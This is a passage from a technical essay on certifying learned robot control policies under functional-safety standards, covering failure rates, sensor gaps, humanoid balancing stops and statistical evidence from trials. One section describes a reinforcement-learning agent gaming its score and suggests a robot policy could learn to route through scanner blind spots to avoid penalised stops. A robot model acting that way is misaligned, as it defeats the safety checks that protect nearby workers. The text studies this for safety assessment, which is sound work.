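A control system that does not meet all four of these conditions becomes safety-related, and its developers must follow the standard's requirements for the integrity level that matches their claim. IEC (2010) has since replaced the first edition, so a formal assessment should cite the newer wording. For machines, the guidance on IEC 62061 is stricter in one respect, because it gives the ordinary control system no credit. The four conditions are still a good check on whether a learned policy belongs outside the safety case.

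Before applying the first condition, we have to decide what counts as a dangerous failure. The clause covers failures of the control system, and a swing at a glossy parcel is not a failure in the usual sense. A literal reading would therefore exclude the events that matter. The sensible reading counts every hazardous event the policy causes as a dangerous failure.

On that reading, whether the policy meets the data condition depends on how low a rate of hazardous events its developer claims. Databases and reliability analyses describe components, so the data for the policy has to come from operating experience. A few weeks of trials could support a claimed rate of one hazardous event every two hours. Supporting a rate of 10⁻⁵ per hour at 95% confidence takes about 300,000 hours without a hazardous event, and the policy version and operating conditions have to stay similar throughout.

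The 10⁻⁵ limit restricts what a developer may claim about an uncertified controller, not how well the controller must perform. However good the controller is, the safety functions must be able to cope with one dangerous failure every 100,000 hours. In *Do Control Systems That Place Demands On A Safety-Related System Have To...*, Omron reproduces an IEC summary that describes this as allowing for a failure rate above the limit. A policy with 0.048 hazardous events an hour is 4,800 times above the limit, so it meets the condition. A developer who wants to claim a rate between 10⁻⁶ and 10⁻⁵ would have to meet the requirements for SIL 1. These were written for conventional software, and it's doubtful that a large network trained on demonstrations could meet them.

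Foreseeing every failure mode is the hardest of the four. Nobody can list the scenes that will confuse a network, but for a fixed arm the assessor may only need to list what the arm could do: reach any point within its range, at full speed, with the heaviest permitted load, and let go at any moment. If the safety functions can handle all of that, the cause of a motion doesn't matter. This works much less well for a humanoid that accepts spoken instructions. It may put a box on a staircase or carry a pan of hot oil past someone at a permitted speed, and a list of positions, speeds and forces would include neither hazard.

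Independence depends mostly on design, and designers can lose it in ways that a wiring diagram doesn't show. IEC's draft treats systems as independent only if they work in different ways, use different types of equipment, share no parts or services whose failure could disable them all, share no maintenance or test procedures, and are physically apart. A laser scanner can meet most of these conditions when paired with a vision policy, but a camera-based person detector on the same computer as the policy cannot. Even with separate computers, the low sun that makes the policy misjudge a parcel may also blind the detector, so the demand and the failure occur together. Multiplying a demand rate by an average PFD would then understate the danger.

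### Demands the function cannot sense

The analysis so far has assumed that the safety function senses every demand. In practice it senses only what its designers specified, and its PFH measures only how often it fails to do that. A scanner that watches a horizontal plane at shin height may work perfectly and still not detect someone leaning over the plane towards the gripper. A speed limit does not protect someone whose foot is under the gripper when a casting slips out.

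If u is the share of harmful demands that the function cannot sense, then with frequent demands

accidents per hour ≈ PFH + D × u

Take the 0.5 harmful demands an hour again and suppose, as an illustration, that one in 10,000 is undetectable. The second term is

0.5 × 0.0001 = 5 × 10⁻⁵ accidents per hour

against a PFH of 10⁻⁷. The undetectable demands cause 500 times as many accidents as failures of the safety function, or about one every ten working years. Replacing the function with one that has a PFH of 10⁻⁸ would lower the total by less than 0.2%. For the two terms to be equal, no more than one demand in five million could escape the sensors.

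The policy's error rate therefore matters here. Reducing errors from 0.5 to 0.05 an hour made almost no difference in the earlier table, but here it prevents nearly nine-tenths of the accidents if u stays the same. But u may change, because developers can most easily fix the errors that trigger a stop, which appear in the log. The remaining errors may therefore be harder to sense.

Some of these gaps occur in ordinary safety designs. In *Reinforcement Learning for Safety Testing*, Huck, Kaiser and colleagues (2023) simulated a mobile robot that delivers parts in a car factory. Ceiling cameras tracked the robot and the workers, a controller predicted where each worker would go, and laser scanner fields around the robot triggered a stop as a backup. They then used reinforcement learning, in which software learns by trial and error to raise a score, to control the simulated worker. The score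 rose as the worker came close to the moving robot and jumped when they collided. They did not count a collision as a safety flaw if the worker walked into a stationary robot or ran into a moving one from behind.

In one of the collisions, the trained worker had learned to approach through a gap between the scanner fields. Nothing in the scanner was broken, so this accident would not count toward its PFH. The team ran three starting positions with no scanner, a 1.25 m field and a 2 m field. Even with the 2 m field, every search method found at least five of the nine types of collision the team had defined. The types differ partly in whether the scanner had triggered, so some were probably late stops rather than missed detections.

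The robot in this study used a conventional predictive controller, not a learned policy, but the gap would exist with any controller. A learned policy might even learn to exploit it. If training penalises protective stops, a route through a place where the scanner detects nobody scores better than one that causes a stop. Huck and colleagues saw similar behaviour in their simulated worker. Under one version of the scoring, it repeatedly stepped in front of the robot and then backed out of the scanner field so that the robot restarted, which earned points without ever causing a collision. They fixed this by rewarding only the riskiest moment of each run.

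Such a search shows that a gap exists, but it can't give a value for u, because the simulated worker tried to get hit and real workers usually don't. The best trained version found more collisions than random movement in 24 of 27 comparisons, but only slightly more types of collision, so a search with random movements is also worth running.

### A learned model inside the safety function

A safety function can sense more by including a learned model. The certified and uncertified parts are then no longer cleanly separated, so the model's errors count towards the function's PFH.

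*Vision-Based Safe Human-Robot Collaboration with Uncertainty Guarantees* (Thumm, Frei and colleagues, 2026) uses learned models to predict where a person's body will be. Conventional methods assume that any part of the body may move in any direction at up to 2 m/s, which is safe but makes the robot stop often. The new system estimates the person's pose from camera images 25 times a second and uses the last 50 poses, two seconds of movement, to predict the next ten. It draws a sphere around the predicted position of each of 13 joints. A separate program checks whether the robot's next movement, followed by a full stop, could enter the space those spheres cover. If it could, the robot carries on with the last movement that passed the check, which ends in a stop.

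Conformal prediction, which uses past errors to set a margin, determines the size of the spheres. The network outputs an uncertainty estimate for each joint. On recordings kept out of training, the team divided each actual error by that estimate and found the ratio that 99.99% of cases stayed below. Multiplying new estimates by this ratio gives the radius. The guarantee holds if new movements statistically resemble the recordings. The median sphere has 7.6 times less volume than under the 2 m/s assumption, so the robot can work closer to people.

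Thumm and colleagues then calculate a PFH as

cycles per hour × P(prediction failure) × P(dangerous failure, given a prediction failure)

The system checks the robot's movement every 4 milliseconds, or 900,000 times an hour. A prediction fails if any joint leaves its sphere at any of the ten steps, and the upper bound on that probability is 0.013. Most such failures are harmless because the person is nowhere near the arm. To find out how many are not, the team replayed the failed predictions at random positions around a simulated robot, 2.65 × 10¹¹ times in all. In four cases the robot touched the person after the check had passed the movement as safe. The corresponding upper bound is about 8.1 × 10⁻¹¹, so

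900,000 × 0.013 × 8.1 × 10⁻¹¹ ≈ 9.5 × 10⁻⁷ per hour

with 99.999% confidence. The conformal margin is essential to this. When the team used the network's own uncertainty estimates with a standard statistical formula instead, the figure was 1.6 × 10⁻², some 17,000 times higher.

The result is just inside PL d, but it depends heavily on the simulated workplace. A person was always within 10 m of the robot but was in its path for only 2.3 minutes an hour, so the PFH already accounts for exposure. If dangerous failures rise in proportion to the time people spend in the robot's path, 2.5 minutes an hour would push the PFH past 10⁻⁶, and it would be nearly 10⁻⁵ for a worker who shares the bench for 23 minutes an hour.

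The 2.65 × 10¹¹ replays also draw on narrow evidence. All the test movements came from one person in a public dataset, and the replays reused 436 failed predictions. Thumm and colleagues shrink the effective sample to allow for overlapping recordings, but the 99.999% figure cannot cover kinds of movement that the test person never made. A detector for unfamiliar inputs, which should help with such movements, removed only 2 of the 436 failures.

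Thumm and colleagues call the bound "necessary but not sufficient" for PL d. ISO 13849-1 also requires a suitable architecture, enough self-diagnosis, protection against faults that affect several parts at once, and measures against systematic and software faults. Their system has a single channel with no redundant hardware, so it cannot by itself meet a fault-tolerant category such as Category 3. The figure of 9.5 × 10⁻⁷ per hour covers only wrong predictions made while the equipment is working. The PL d limit leaves 5 × 10⁻⁸ per hour for all failures of cameras, computers and brakes combined.

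A stricter version of the margin, which covers all joints and all ten steps at once, lowered the bound to 1.9 × 10⁻⁸, but its median sphere was about 4.6 times larger than the standard version's. The sphere was still smaller than under the 2 m/s assumption. The stricter version seems the better starting point for a first application near people.

### When cutting power is itself a hazard

All of these designs assume that a robot is safe once it has stopped. An arm with its brakes on stays where it is without computation or power, but a walking humanoid falls over if it loses power.

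In *Toward Certified Functional Safety for Industrial Humanoid Robots*, Ding, Cui and colleagues (2026) call this the fail-passive gap. At Siemens, they built a cell of about 3 m by 1.5 m in which a Unitree G1 humanoid moves a small cube between two stations. A light curtain guards the open side. When someone breaks the beam, a certified safety controller sends a stop command by radio, and the robot's balancing policy has to bring the robot to a standstill while keeping it on its feet.

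To find where certification breaks down, the team compared the cell with a conventional Siemens emergency stop:

| Part of the function | PFH in the conventional stop | In the humanoid cell |
|---|---|---|
| Detection | 9.1 × 10⁻¹⁰ | Certified parts, can be calculated |
| Evaluation | 5.0 × 10⁻⁹ | Certified parts, can be calculated |
| Reaction | 1.45 × 10⁻⁹ (two contactors cut the power) | No value: radio reception on an uncertified computer, then the balancing policy |

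The PFH values in the conventional function add up to 7.4 × 10⁻⁹ per hour, which is PL e. The humanoid's function has no total because nobody has established a PFH for its last part, and better light curtains will not change that. The balancing policy also fits IEC's description of continuous mode, since it keeps the machine safe as part of normal operation and its failure leads directly to a fall.

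On an arm, the policy's errors place demands on the stop function. On a humanoid, every stop also places a demand on the policy, which has to keep the robot balanced. Ding and colleagues point out that braking too hard can tip the robot over, and that a robot with one foot in the air has to put it down before it can stand still. Suppose people break the light curtain's beam twice an hour and one stop in 10,000 ends in a fall. That gives 2 × 10⁻⁴ falls an hour, or one every 5,000 hours, even if the light curtain and its controller never fail.

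The team interrupted communication in four ways, three times each, and the robot came to a balanced standstill within 0.5 to 1.3 seconds every time. This is encouraging as a demonstration, but twelve trials are too few to estimate the fall rate precisely. If one stop in five ended in a fall, there would still be about a 7% chance of twelve good stops in a row.

The uncertified part also determines how far away the light curtain must be. Under ISO 13855, the standard for positioning safeguards, the distance includes a person's approach speed (1.6 m/s when walking) multiplied by the total stopping time. Ding and colleagues put the worst case at about 1.1 seconds, including up to 1.0 second for the robot itself to stop. That total uses the typical radio delay, but the system tolerates 192 milliseconds before it treats the link as lost. With that delay, the largest values they list add up to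 1.27 seconds, which lengthens the approach distance from roughly 1.8 m to 2.0 m. An assessor should use the longer distance and add an allowance for the humanoid walking towards the curtain as it stops.

Ding and colleagues recommend limiting how often stops occur, keeping the walking speed within what the robot can recover from, and treating a balancing fault as a fall hazard that needs physical protection, until there is a defensible estimate of how often the balancing policy fails. Only the physical protection still works when the policy fails. For a robot that can topple in any direction, that protection probably means keeping people at least the robot's height away, which rules out much of the close work that humanoids are supposed to do.

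## How many hours of evidence a claim needs

Ding and colleagues' humanoid stopped twelve times without falling, which at 95% confidence rules out only a fall probability above about 22% per stop. A claim of at most one hazardous event in 100,000 hours needs far more evidence.

### The bound when nothing happens

If hazardous events happen independently at a constant rate of λ per hour, the number of events in T hours follows a Poisson distribution, and the probability of seeing none is e^(−λT).

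After T hours without an event, high rates have become hard to believe. The upper 95% confidence bound is the rate at which such a clean run would happen only one time in 20:

e^(−λT) = 0.05

λT = ln 20 ≈ 3.0

T ≈ 3.0 / λ

The table applies this to robots that each work 2,000 hours a year.

| Claimed upper bound (events per hour) | Event-free hours needed | Years for one robot | Years for 100 robots |
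|---|---|---|---|
| 10⁻² | 300 | 0.15 | 0.0015 (3 hours each) |
| 10⁻³ | 3,000 | 1.5 | 0.015 (30 hours each) |
| 10⁻⁵ | 300,000 | 150 | 1.5 |
| 10⁻⁶ | 3 million | 1,500 | 15 |
| 10⁻⁷ | 30 million | 15,000 | 150 |

Robots that work around the clock accumulate the required hours 4.4 times sooner. Raising the confidence level to 99% increases the multiplier from 3.0 to 4.6, while lowering it to 50% reduces the multiplier to 0.69. Kalra and Paddock, in *Driving to Safety*, a 2016 RAND Corporation report on self-driving cars, note that the automotive industry sometimes uses 50% for vehicle components. An assessor should therefore state the confidence level along with the rate.

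The 95% means that if the true rate were above the bound, the run would have had at most a 5% chance of finishing without a hazardous event. It does not mean that the rate has a 95% probability of being below the bound. Calculating that probability would also require an assumption, made before the trial, about what the rate is likely to be.

Developers also need a policy whose true event rate is well below the claimed bound. A policy whose true rate equals the bound has only a 5% chance of getting through the trial without an event, while one whose rate is a tenth of the bound has a 74% chance.

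The last column assumes that 100 robots working for one hour provide as much evidence as one robot working for 100 hours. That is doubtful if the robots all handle the same parcels under the same lighting on the same afternoon. *Conservative Software Reliability Assessments Using Collections of Bayesian Inference Problems* (Salako and Muhammad, 2025) cites earlier results in which small departures from independence changed the conclusions significantly. Spreading the hours over sites and seasons is safer than collecting them as fast as possible.

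### When an event does happen

One event does not end the trial, but it makes the claim more expensive. The bound is now the rate at which one event or fewer would have had a 5% chance. With m = λT,

e^(−m) × (1 + m) = 0.05, which gives m ≈ 4.74

For two events, the multiplier is 6.30. Supporting a claim of 10⁻³ events per hour therefore takes 3,000 hours with no events, 4,740 with one and 6,300 with two.

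For the month's log in the earlier illustration, the same method gives an upper bound of 0.085 per hour on the overall rate, which was estimated at 0.05. The estimated rate of 0.4 per hour with a person in reach is based on only four events, and its upper bound is 0.92 per hour.

The assessor has to choose the number of hours and the permitted number of events before the trial begins. Suppose someone plans 3,000 hours, sees one event, and extends the trial to 4,740. A policy whose true rate is exactly 10⁻³ per hour then has two chances to pass, which raises its probability of passing from 5% to 7.6%, and each further extension would raise it again.

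Measuring a rate takes much longer than bounding it. Kalra and Paddock calculate that an estimate within 20% of the true value, at 95% confidence, requires about 96 events. A policy that averages 10⁻³ events per hour would take about 96,000 hours to produce that many.

After an event, developers will usually want to retrain the policy and restart the count from zero. Salako and Muhammad cite a 1997 result by Littlewood and Wright that it is more conservative to keep the failure and the earlier successes in the count and assume the fix changed nothing.

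### Three policies that work near people

How much this matters depends on what the risk assessment asks of the policy. The three cases below are illustrations.

The parcel arm operates behind certified stop and speed functions. If its assessor claims only that the policy causes at most one harmful demand in 100 hours, the claim needs 300 hours of operation without a harmful demand. That is about eight weeks on one shift, which most developers can manage.

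The trial does not show that the safety functions can sense every demand, however. Suppose the assessor wants the rate of undetectable demands to be at most 10⁻⁶ per hour. If there is one demand per 100 hours, no more than one in 10,000 may escape the sensors. To show this by counting, the assessor would need to see the sensors catch 30,000 demands in a row. That would take 3 million hours, as long as showing the 10⁻⁶ rate directly. The assessor therefore has to estimate the undetectable share another way, such as from a drawing of what the scanners cover or a series of staged approaches.

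Real deployments can be much shorter than 300 hours. *Learning-augmented robotic automation for real-world manufacturing* (Kim, Nguyen and colleagues, 2026) describes a two-armed robot that the Korean company Neuromeka ran on its own electric-motor production line. Learned controllers inserted and soldered cables for 5 hours 10 minutes without a fence, and the robot slowed or stopped when workers approached. Even if none of its movements was hazardous, a run of that length supports only an upper bound of 0.58 hazardous events per hour. Lowering the bound to 10⁻² per hour would take 58 such runs. Two of the 324 soldering operations failed, a success rate of 99.4%. The upper bound on the failure probability is about 1.9%, three times the observed failure rate.

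Suppose the risk estimate relies on the policy itself causing at most 10⁻⁵ hazardous events per hour, the lowest rate a developer may claim for an uncertified controller under IEC's draft clause. To support that claim, a company with 100 robots on single shifts needs 18 months of operation with no hazardous event and no change of policy version. One event extends this to nearly two and a half years. A start-up with five robots needs 30 years even with no events. The claim is therefore practical only for an established fleet, and even then the developer will be under constant pressure to update the policy before the count is complete.

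A humanoid's balancing policy may have to be as dependable as a PL d safety function (10⁻⁷ to 10⁻⁶ dangerous failures per hour). Showing that it is takes between 3 million and 30 million hours of evidence. A fleet of 10,000 humanoids could collect 3 million hours in eight weeks, but they would be working with an untested policy during that time.

Testing the robot's stops directly, instead of running it for hours of normal operation, shortens the test. If people trigger two stops an hour and the limit is 10⁻⁶ falls per hour, no more than one stop in 2 million may end in a fall. Showing this takes 6 million stops without a fall. If each test stop takes a minute, that is 100,000 hours, or six weeks for 100 robots running day and night. This test misses falls that happen while the robot is walking, and the test stops have to resemble real ones in speed, load and footing.

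### What force and speed limits change

A limit on force or speed makes the policy's errors less harmful, so the assessor can accept more of them. *How Many Miles of Driving Would It Take* (Bishop, 2016), a mailing-list reply to Kalra and Paddock's report, makes this point about cars. Self-driving cars will still have seat belts and air bags, so Bishop suggested counting crashes instead of deaths. He read from Kalra and Paddock's graph that about a million miles would then be enough, which 100 cars could drive in a year at 10,000 miles each.

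Suppose a robot may cause at most 10⁻⁶ serious injuries per hour. If half of all contacts with a fast arm cause serious injury, contacts must stay below 2 × 10⁻⁶ per hour, and showing that takes 1.5 million hours. If certified limits reduce the risk so that only one contact in 1,000 causes serious injury, contacts need only stay below 10⁻³ per hour, which 3,000 hours can show.

The reduction in severity is plausible because kinetic energy rises with the square of speed. An arm moving at 250 mm/s has one-sixteenth of the energy it has at 1 m/s. The one-in-1,000 figure needs its own evidence, but this can come from force measurements and injury data, without waiting for accidents.

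The limits don't protect workers from the soldering iron in the Neuromeka cell, which can burn someone at any speed. A contact rate of 10⁻³ per hour also means two contacts in a working year. Workers may reasonably object to that even if every contact is harmless.

### Choosing the target

One way to set a target is to begin with the risk that one person may tolerate and work backwards. Britain's Health and Safety Executive has long treated a yearly risk of death of 1 in 1,000 as the limit of what is tolerable for workers, and 1 in a million as broadly acceptable. Suppose, as an illustration, that an assessor allows 1 in 100,000 a year for one robot. The robot works 2,000 hours a year, a particular worker is in reach 5% of the time and fails to avoid half of the hazardous motions, and one contact in 1,000 is fatal. The permitted rate is

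10⁻⁵ / (2,000 × 0.05 × 0.5 × 0.001) = 2 × 10⁻⁴ hazardous events per hour

which takes 15,000 event-free hours to show. For someone who works beside the robot all day, the permitted rate falls to 10⁻⁵ and the evidence rises to 300,000 hours.

The main argument for this approach is that it protects the most exposed person, but it ignores fleet size. If 100,000 such robots each had one exposed worker, they would kill about one person a year. Aviation takes the fleet into account. Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, explain that the limit of 10⁻⁹ catastrophic failures per hour for a critical aircraft system corresponds to a 10% chance of at least one such failure among 1,000 aircraft over 30 years.

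Kalra and Paddock use parity with human performance as the standard, asking whether self-driving cars do at least as well as American drivers, whose rates in 2013 were 1.09 deaths and 77 reported injuries per 100 million miles. The argument for parity is that rejecting a machine that performs as well as people protects nobody. Littlewood and Strigini accept this argument for tasks that people do badly, and suggest that a moderately dependable surgical robot might already reduce risk. They also warn that "no worse than before" is often ambiguous when a new computer does more than the old equipment did.

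The hours of evidence needed to show that a warehouse robot is as safe as a human worker depend on which human injuries are counted. For illustration, if three in every 100 full-time workers are injured each year, the rate is 1.5 × 10⁻⁵ per hour, and showing that a robot matches it takes 200,000 injury-free hours. But that rate includes falls from ladders and forklift accidents. If the robot takes over tasks that cause a tenth of the injuries, the fair comparison is 1.5 × 10⁻⁶ per hour, which takes 2 million injury-free hours to show.

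The PL bands are a third source of targets. Thumm and colleagues aim for PL d because collaborative robot applications commonly require it, and their learned model serves as a safety function. Littlewood and Strigini argue more generally that it's unreasonable to exempt software from numerical treatment where engineers apply it to other risks. But a PL band is the wrong target for a policy that only places demands on a certified function, because the band limits the PFH of that function.

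For most policies, the tolerable risk to the most exposed worker seems the best starting point, because the assessor then has to write down exposure, avoidance and severity. Parity is a useful check on the result.

### Why testing alone cannot show very low rates

Littlewood and Strigini asked what a long clean run allows an observer to predict. If the observer starts with no opinion about the failure rate and sees t₀ hours without a failure, the probability of at least t more is

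t₀ / (t₀ + t)

After 3,000 hours without failure, a system has an even chance of running another 3,000 without failure, but only a 1% chance of running another 297,000. To have an even chance of a billion hours without failure, the observer would first have to watch it run without failure for a billion hours, or 114,000 years.

Finding and fixing faults doesn't solve the problem, because the frequent faults appear first and the rare ones remain. In test data from a command and control system, total test time rose from 6,380 to 74,364 time units between the 40th and the 130th failure, while the estimated mean time to the next failure rose from 289 to 1,054 units. The software became less than four times as reliable after nearly 12 times as much testing. A developer who retrains a policy on its logged errors should probably expect similar diminishing returns.

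In the same year, Butler and Finelli calculated how long testing would take NASA in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*. For a system with a 10⁻⁹ chance of failure in a 10-hour mission, the expected wait for one failure is over a million years with one test unit, and 114 years with 10,000. They also fitted a trend to one program's falling error rate. If the trend continued, engineers would have to remove 23 faults, and finding the last one alone would take 340,000 years.

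Butler and Finelli also considered speeding up the tests. A system that receives one input a month, but takes only a tenth of a second to test on each input, could reach the same standard in 16 days. They doubted this would help in practice, because slow systems usually take longer to process each input and someone has to check every answer. The humanoid's stops are a partial exception, because a test rig can trigger them far more often than people do and a fall is easy to recognise.

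Kalra and Paddock applied the event-free bound to driving. To show that self-driving cars match human drivers on deaths, the cars would have to drive 275 million miles without a death, which would take 100 cars 12.5 years of driving day and night. A few million miles could be enough to show the same for injuries and crashes.

These arguments rest on arithmetic, so better models of testing won't overcome them, but they still allow some claims about a robot. Butler and Finelli call rates below 10⁻⁷ per hour "ultrareliability", and 10⁻⁷ is also the lower limit of PL d. A fleet of 100 robots can realistically demonstrate a rate of 10⁻⁵ per hour. Demonstrating 10⁻⁶ would take the same fleet 15 years with an unchanged policy, so evidence from operation alone becomes impractical somewhere between those two rates.

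### Adding what the assessor already believes

The classic bounds do not use anything known about the policy before the trial. Bayesian estimation starts with a prior, a probability distribution describing what the assessor believes about the rate, and updates it with the evidence.

When events occur at a constant rate, the convenient prior for that rate is a gamma distribution with parameters a and b and mean a/b. Littlewood and Strigini show that after x events in T hours, the updated belief is also a gamma distribution, with parameters a + x and b + T. The prior therefore works much like a record of b imaginary hours of earlier operation.

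Suppose three assessors watch the same 3,000-hour trial. All set a = 1. One has no opinion and sets b = 0. The other two have some confidence in the design and set b to 27,000 and 297,000. The table gives the rate of hazardous behavior that each assessor is 95% sure the policy does not exceed.

| Imaginary event-free hours (b) | Before the trial | After 3,000 hours, no events | After 3,000 hours, one event |
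|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | No bound | 1.0 × 10⁻³ | 1.6 × 10⁻³ |
| 27,000 | 1.1 × 10⁻⁴ | 1.0 × 10⁻⁴ | 1.6 × 10⁻⁴ |
| 297,000 | 1.01 × 10⁻⁵ | 1.00 × 10⁻⁵ | 1.6 × 10⁻⁵ |

The assessor with no opinion gets the same bound as the classic formula. The most confident assessor gets a bound 100 times lower, but only 1% of the support for it comes from the trial. The last column is more worrying, because a single event raises the confident assessor's bound by only 58%. This assessor had put the chance of any event in 3,000 hours at only 1%, so it would be sensible to doubt the prior after seeing one.

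Littlewood and Strigini reached the same conclusion. An observer who believes after 1,000 failure-free hours that a system has an even chance of surviving a million hours must essentially have believed it before the test. In one of their examples, the observer already put the chance of surviving a million hours at 46% before the test.

### Claiming only what the assessor can defend

A gamma prior also involves many assumptions that nobody has evidence for. An assessor may be able to defend the statement "I am 90% sure that the rate is below 10⁻⁷", but not the exact shape of the prior. Conservative Bayesian inference, which Strigini, Povyakalo, Bishop, Zhao and colleagues developed over several papers, requires only the defensible statement and gives the least favourable result among all priors that agree with it.

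Zhao, Robu and colleagues (2019), in *Assessing the Safety and Reliability of Autonomous Vehicles from Road Testing*, worked this out for cars. Suppose the assessor has prior confidence θ that the rate is at most ε, and wants to claim that it is at most some higher value p. With no events, the worst prior puts all the favourable belief exactly at ε and all the rest just above p. In terms of hours, and for small rates, the confidence in the claim after T event-free hours is

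θe^(−εT) / [θe^(−εT) + (1 − θ)e^(−pT)]

Setting this to 0.95 and solving for T gives

T = ln[19(1 − θ)/θ] / (p − ε)

Consider the claim of 10⁻⁵ per hour again, with ε = 10⁻⁷.

| Prior confidence that the rate is at most 10⁻⁷ | Event-free hours needed |
|---|---|
| 10% | 519,000 |
| 50% | 297,000 |
| 90% | 75,000 |
| 95% | 0 |

An assessor who is 50% sure of the claim before testing needs almost as many hours as the classic 300,000, and one who is 10% sure needs more. An assessor who is 90% sure needs only a quarter of the hours. One who is 95% sure already has the required confidence and needs no trial, so the basis for that 95% should be examined carefully. Zhao and colleagues found the same pattern for showing that self-driving cars match human drivers on deaths. The classic method requires 275 million miles, compared with 69 million for an assessor with 90% prior confidence that the cars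 are 100 times safer and 476 million for one with 10%.

No amount of testing supports a claim of a rate below ε, because the assessor has stated no belief about lower rates. The saving also disappears if an event occurs. In one example with a single death, the conservative method required 3.9 billion miles even with 90% prior confidence, while a uniform prior, which treats all failure probabilities as equally likely, required 1.15 billion. The conservative method requires more because, after an event, the worst prior assumes that a good car would have been almost perfect, which makes a death very strong evidence that this car is not a good one.

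A prior that looks neutral can understate how much evidence a claim needs. Salako and Muhammad considered software that has to handle its next 46 demands correctly with 99% probability. Under a uniform prior, 4,602 failure-free demands are enough to support that claim. They then looked for the worst prior that gives three ranges of failure probability the same probabilities as the uniform prior does. The requirement rose to between 39,294 and 46,861 demands, depending on where they divided the ranges. Under some divisions, no number of later successes would be enough after a single failure.

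### Where a strong prior could come from

The reduction in hours is justified only if the 90% is. A developer may support that figure with a good record on earlier policies. According to Littlewood and Strigini, if a method has succeeded in all n of its previous uses and the assessor had no opinion beforehand, the probability that it succeeds again is (n + 1)/(n + 2). After five good policies, the probability that the sixth is good is 86%, assuming it is similar to the others. Littlewood and Strigini found no accepted measure of similarity for software, and there is little reason to think that one exists for neural networks, whose behaviour can change with the training data.

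Zhao and colleagues see more promise in simple safety subsystems that do not use machine learning, because engineers can verify them by conventional methods. For a robot, these would be the certified stop, the speed limit, or a spring-loaded brake. Verifying them supports a strong belief about how often the whole robot hurts people, but not about how often the policy errs. An assessor who uses the stop function to justify a low hazardous-event rate and then also credits it as a safeguard is counting it twice.

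Some conservative methods start from a probability that the software has no faults at all, an approach that Salako and Muhammad trace to Strigini and Povyakalo. If that probability is 90% and a program has run for some period without failing, it has at least a 97% chance of running for another period of the same length without failing, compared with 50% for an observer who starts with no opinion. The assumption suits the short, fixed program in a safety controller. For a learned policy, it would mean being 90% sure that no scene at the site could make the robot swing the wrong way, and it's hard to imagine evidence for that.

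Another reply is to claim less at first. *Evaluating the Assessment of Software Fault-Freeness* (2014) observes that when an aircraft is certified, it is enough to have confidence in the first six months of a small fleet, rather than in the aircraft's entire working life. Those six months then provide evidence for the next six, with more aircraft. *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software* (2026) describes recent work that combines staged deployment of driverless cars with conservative bounds on the next period.

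A robot developer could do the same. After 3,000 event-free hours, Littlewood and Strigini's formula gives a 91% chance that the next 300 will also be event-free, so the developer might let the fleet's total grow by 10% at each stage. Reaching 300,000 hours would take 49 stages. Each looks reasonably safe, but the chance of getting through all of them without an event is only about 1%, unless the developer had good reason at the start to believe that the policy was much better than its first 3,000 hours could show. Staging does not reduce the 300,000 hours needed, but it limits how many people work near the robots while the rate is still uncertain and lets the developer stop early.

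## Running trials on the real robot

A developer with no fleet yet has to start with trials. In a trial, which researchers often call a rollout, the policy runs from a chosen starting state until it succeeds, fails or runs out of time. Trials need only one robot and a few days, and somebody can watch each one closely. They give an estimate of the probability of a hazardous event per trial, which the assessor converts to an hourly rate using the number of times the robot attempts the task per hour.

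### A procedure for the parcel arm

Suppose an assessor plans 300 trials of the arm beside the walkway, each consisting of one pick. A reasonable procedure is:

1. Fix the policy version and its settings, and change nothing until the last trial is over.
2. Write down the hazardous event and the rule for doubtful cases. If the operator presses the emergency stop because the arm is heading for the walkway, the trial should count as an event even though the arm never got there.
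3. Draw the starting conditions at random from the operating conditions. If 5% of the site's parcels are glossy, about 15 of the 300 trials should use a glossy one.
4. Set the number of trials, and decide what would end the test early.
5. Give the recordings to someone who doesn't know which policy version produced them, and have that person score them.
6. Compute an interval from the raw counts and report both.

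Trials can be hard to score because observers may disagree about whether the robot succeeded. In *Robot Learning as an Empirical Science*, Kress-Gazit, Hashimoto and colleagues (2024) describe three team members watching a robot pour ice into a sink. The robot emptied the cup, hesitated above the table, then put the cup down and tipped it over. Two called this a failure and one called it a success. The paper recommends that the person who designs the behaviour write the criteria and that someone else do the scoring, because a second reader notices ambiguous wording.

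They also recommend keeping the people who demonstrated the task to the robot away from the evaluation, since they know how to arrange a scene so the robot does well. A random draw also helps, because the operator no longer chooses where the parcel goes.

An evaluator comparing two policies should alternate between them from matched starting conditions. In *A Careful Examination of Large Behavior Models for Multitask Dexterous Manipulation* (2025), a study from the Toyota Research Institute, evaluators ran all the policies from one starting condition in random order before moving to the next, so a change in lighting affected every policy about equally. An evaluator with only one policy can still score blind by mixing in recordings of an older version.

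### From counts to an interval

Suppose the event happens in k of n trials, and every trial has the same probability p of an event, independently of the others. The exact upper bound, named after Clopper and Pearson, is the value of p at which k or fewer events would have only a 5% chance:

Σ C(n, j) pʲ (1 − p)ⁿ⁻ʲ = 0.05, summed over j = 0 to k

With no events in n trials, the equation for the 95% upper bound p reduces to (1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05. For n = 300, p is 0.99%, so 300 trials without an event support a claim of "under 1%" but nothing stronger. One event in 300 trials raises the bound to 1.6%. When events are rare, the Poisson bound for hours of operation gives almost the same answer.

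A hazard rate "under 1%" per pick could still mean frequent hazardous events. At 120 picks an hour, 300 picks take two and a half hours, and a 1% rate would produce 1.2 hazardous events an hour.

Success rates usually come with a two-sided interval, which leaves 2.5% on each side. If a policy succeeds in 20 of 20 trials, the lower limit is the success rate at which a perfect run would have a 2.5% chance:

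0.025^(1/20) = 83.2%

So a perfect score in 20 trials is compatible with a policy that fails one time in six.

The textbook interval, p̂ ± 1.96 √(p̂(1 − p̂)/n), where p̂ is the observed rate, breaks down here. At 20 out of 20 its width is zero, as if the policy could never fail. The Wilson interval avoids this by computing the standard error from the candidate rate p instead of the observed one. It contains every p for which

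(p̂ − p)² ≤ z² p(1 − p) / n

with z = 1.96 for 95% confidence.

| Result | Exact 95% interval | Wilson 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| 8 successes in 10 | 44.4% to 97.5% | 49.0% to 94.3% |
| 20 in 20 | 83.2% to 100% | 83.9% to 100% |
| 80 in 100 | 70.8% to 87.3% | 71.1% to 86.7% |

The exact interval covers the true rate at least 95% of the time, whatever that rate is. The Wilson interval is usually a little narrower, and its coverage is close to 95% on average but falls short for some true rates. Either is fine for a rough estimate of a success rate, but the exact bound is safer for a hazard. After 300 trials without a hazard, the one-sided 95% Wilson bound is 0.89%, but a policy with that true rate would have a 6.8% chance of producing no hazards in 300 trials, which is more than the 5% allowed at 95% confidence.

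### When 300 trials are worth 100

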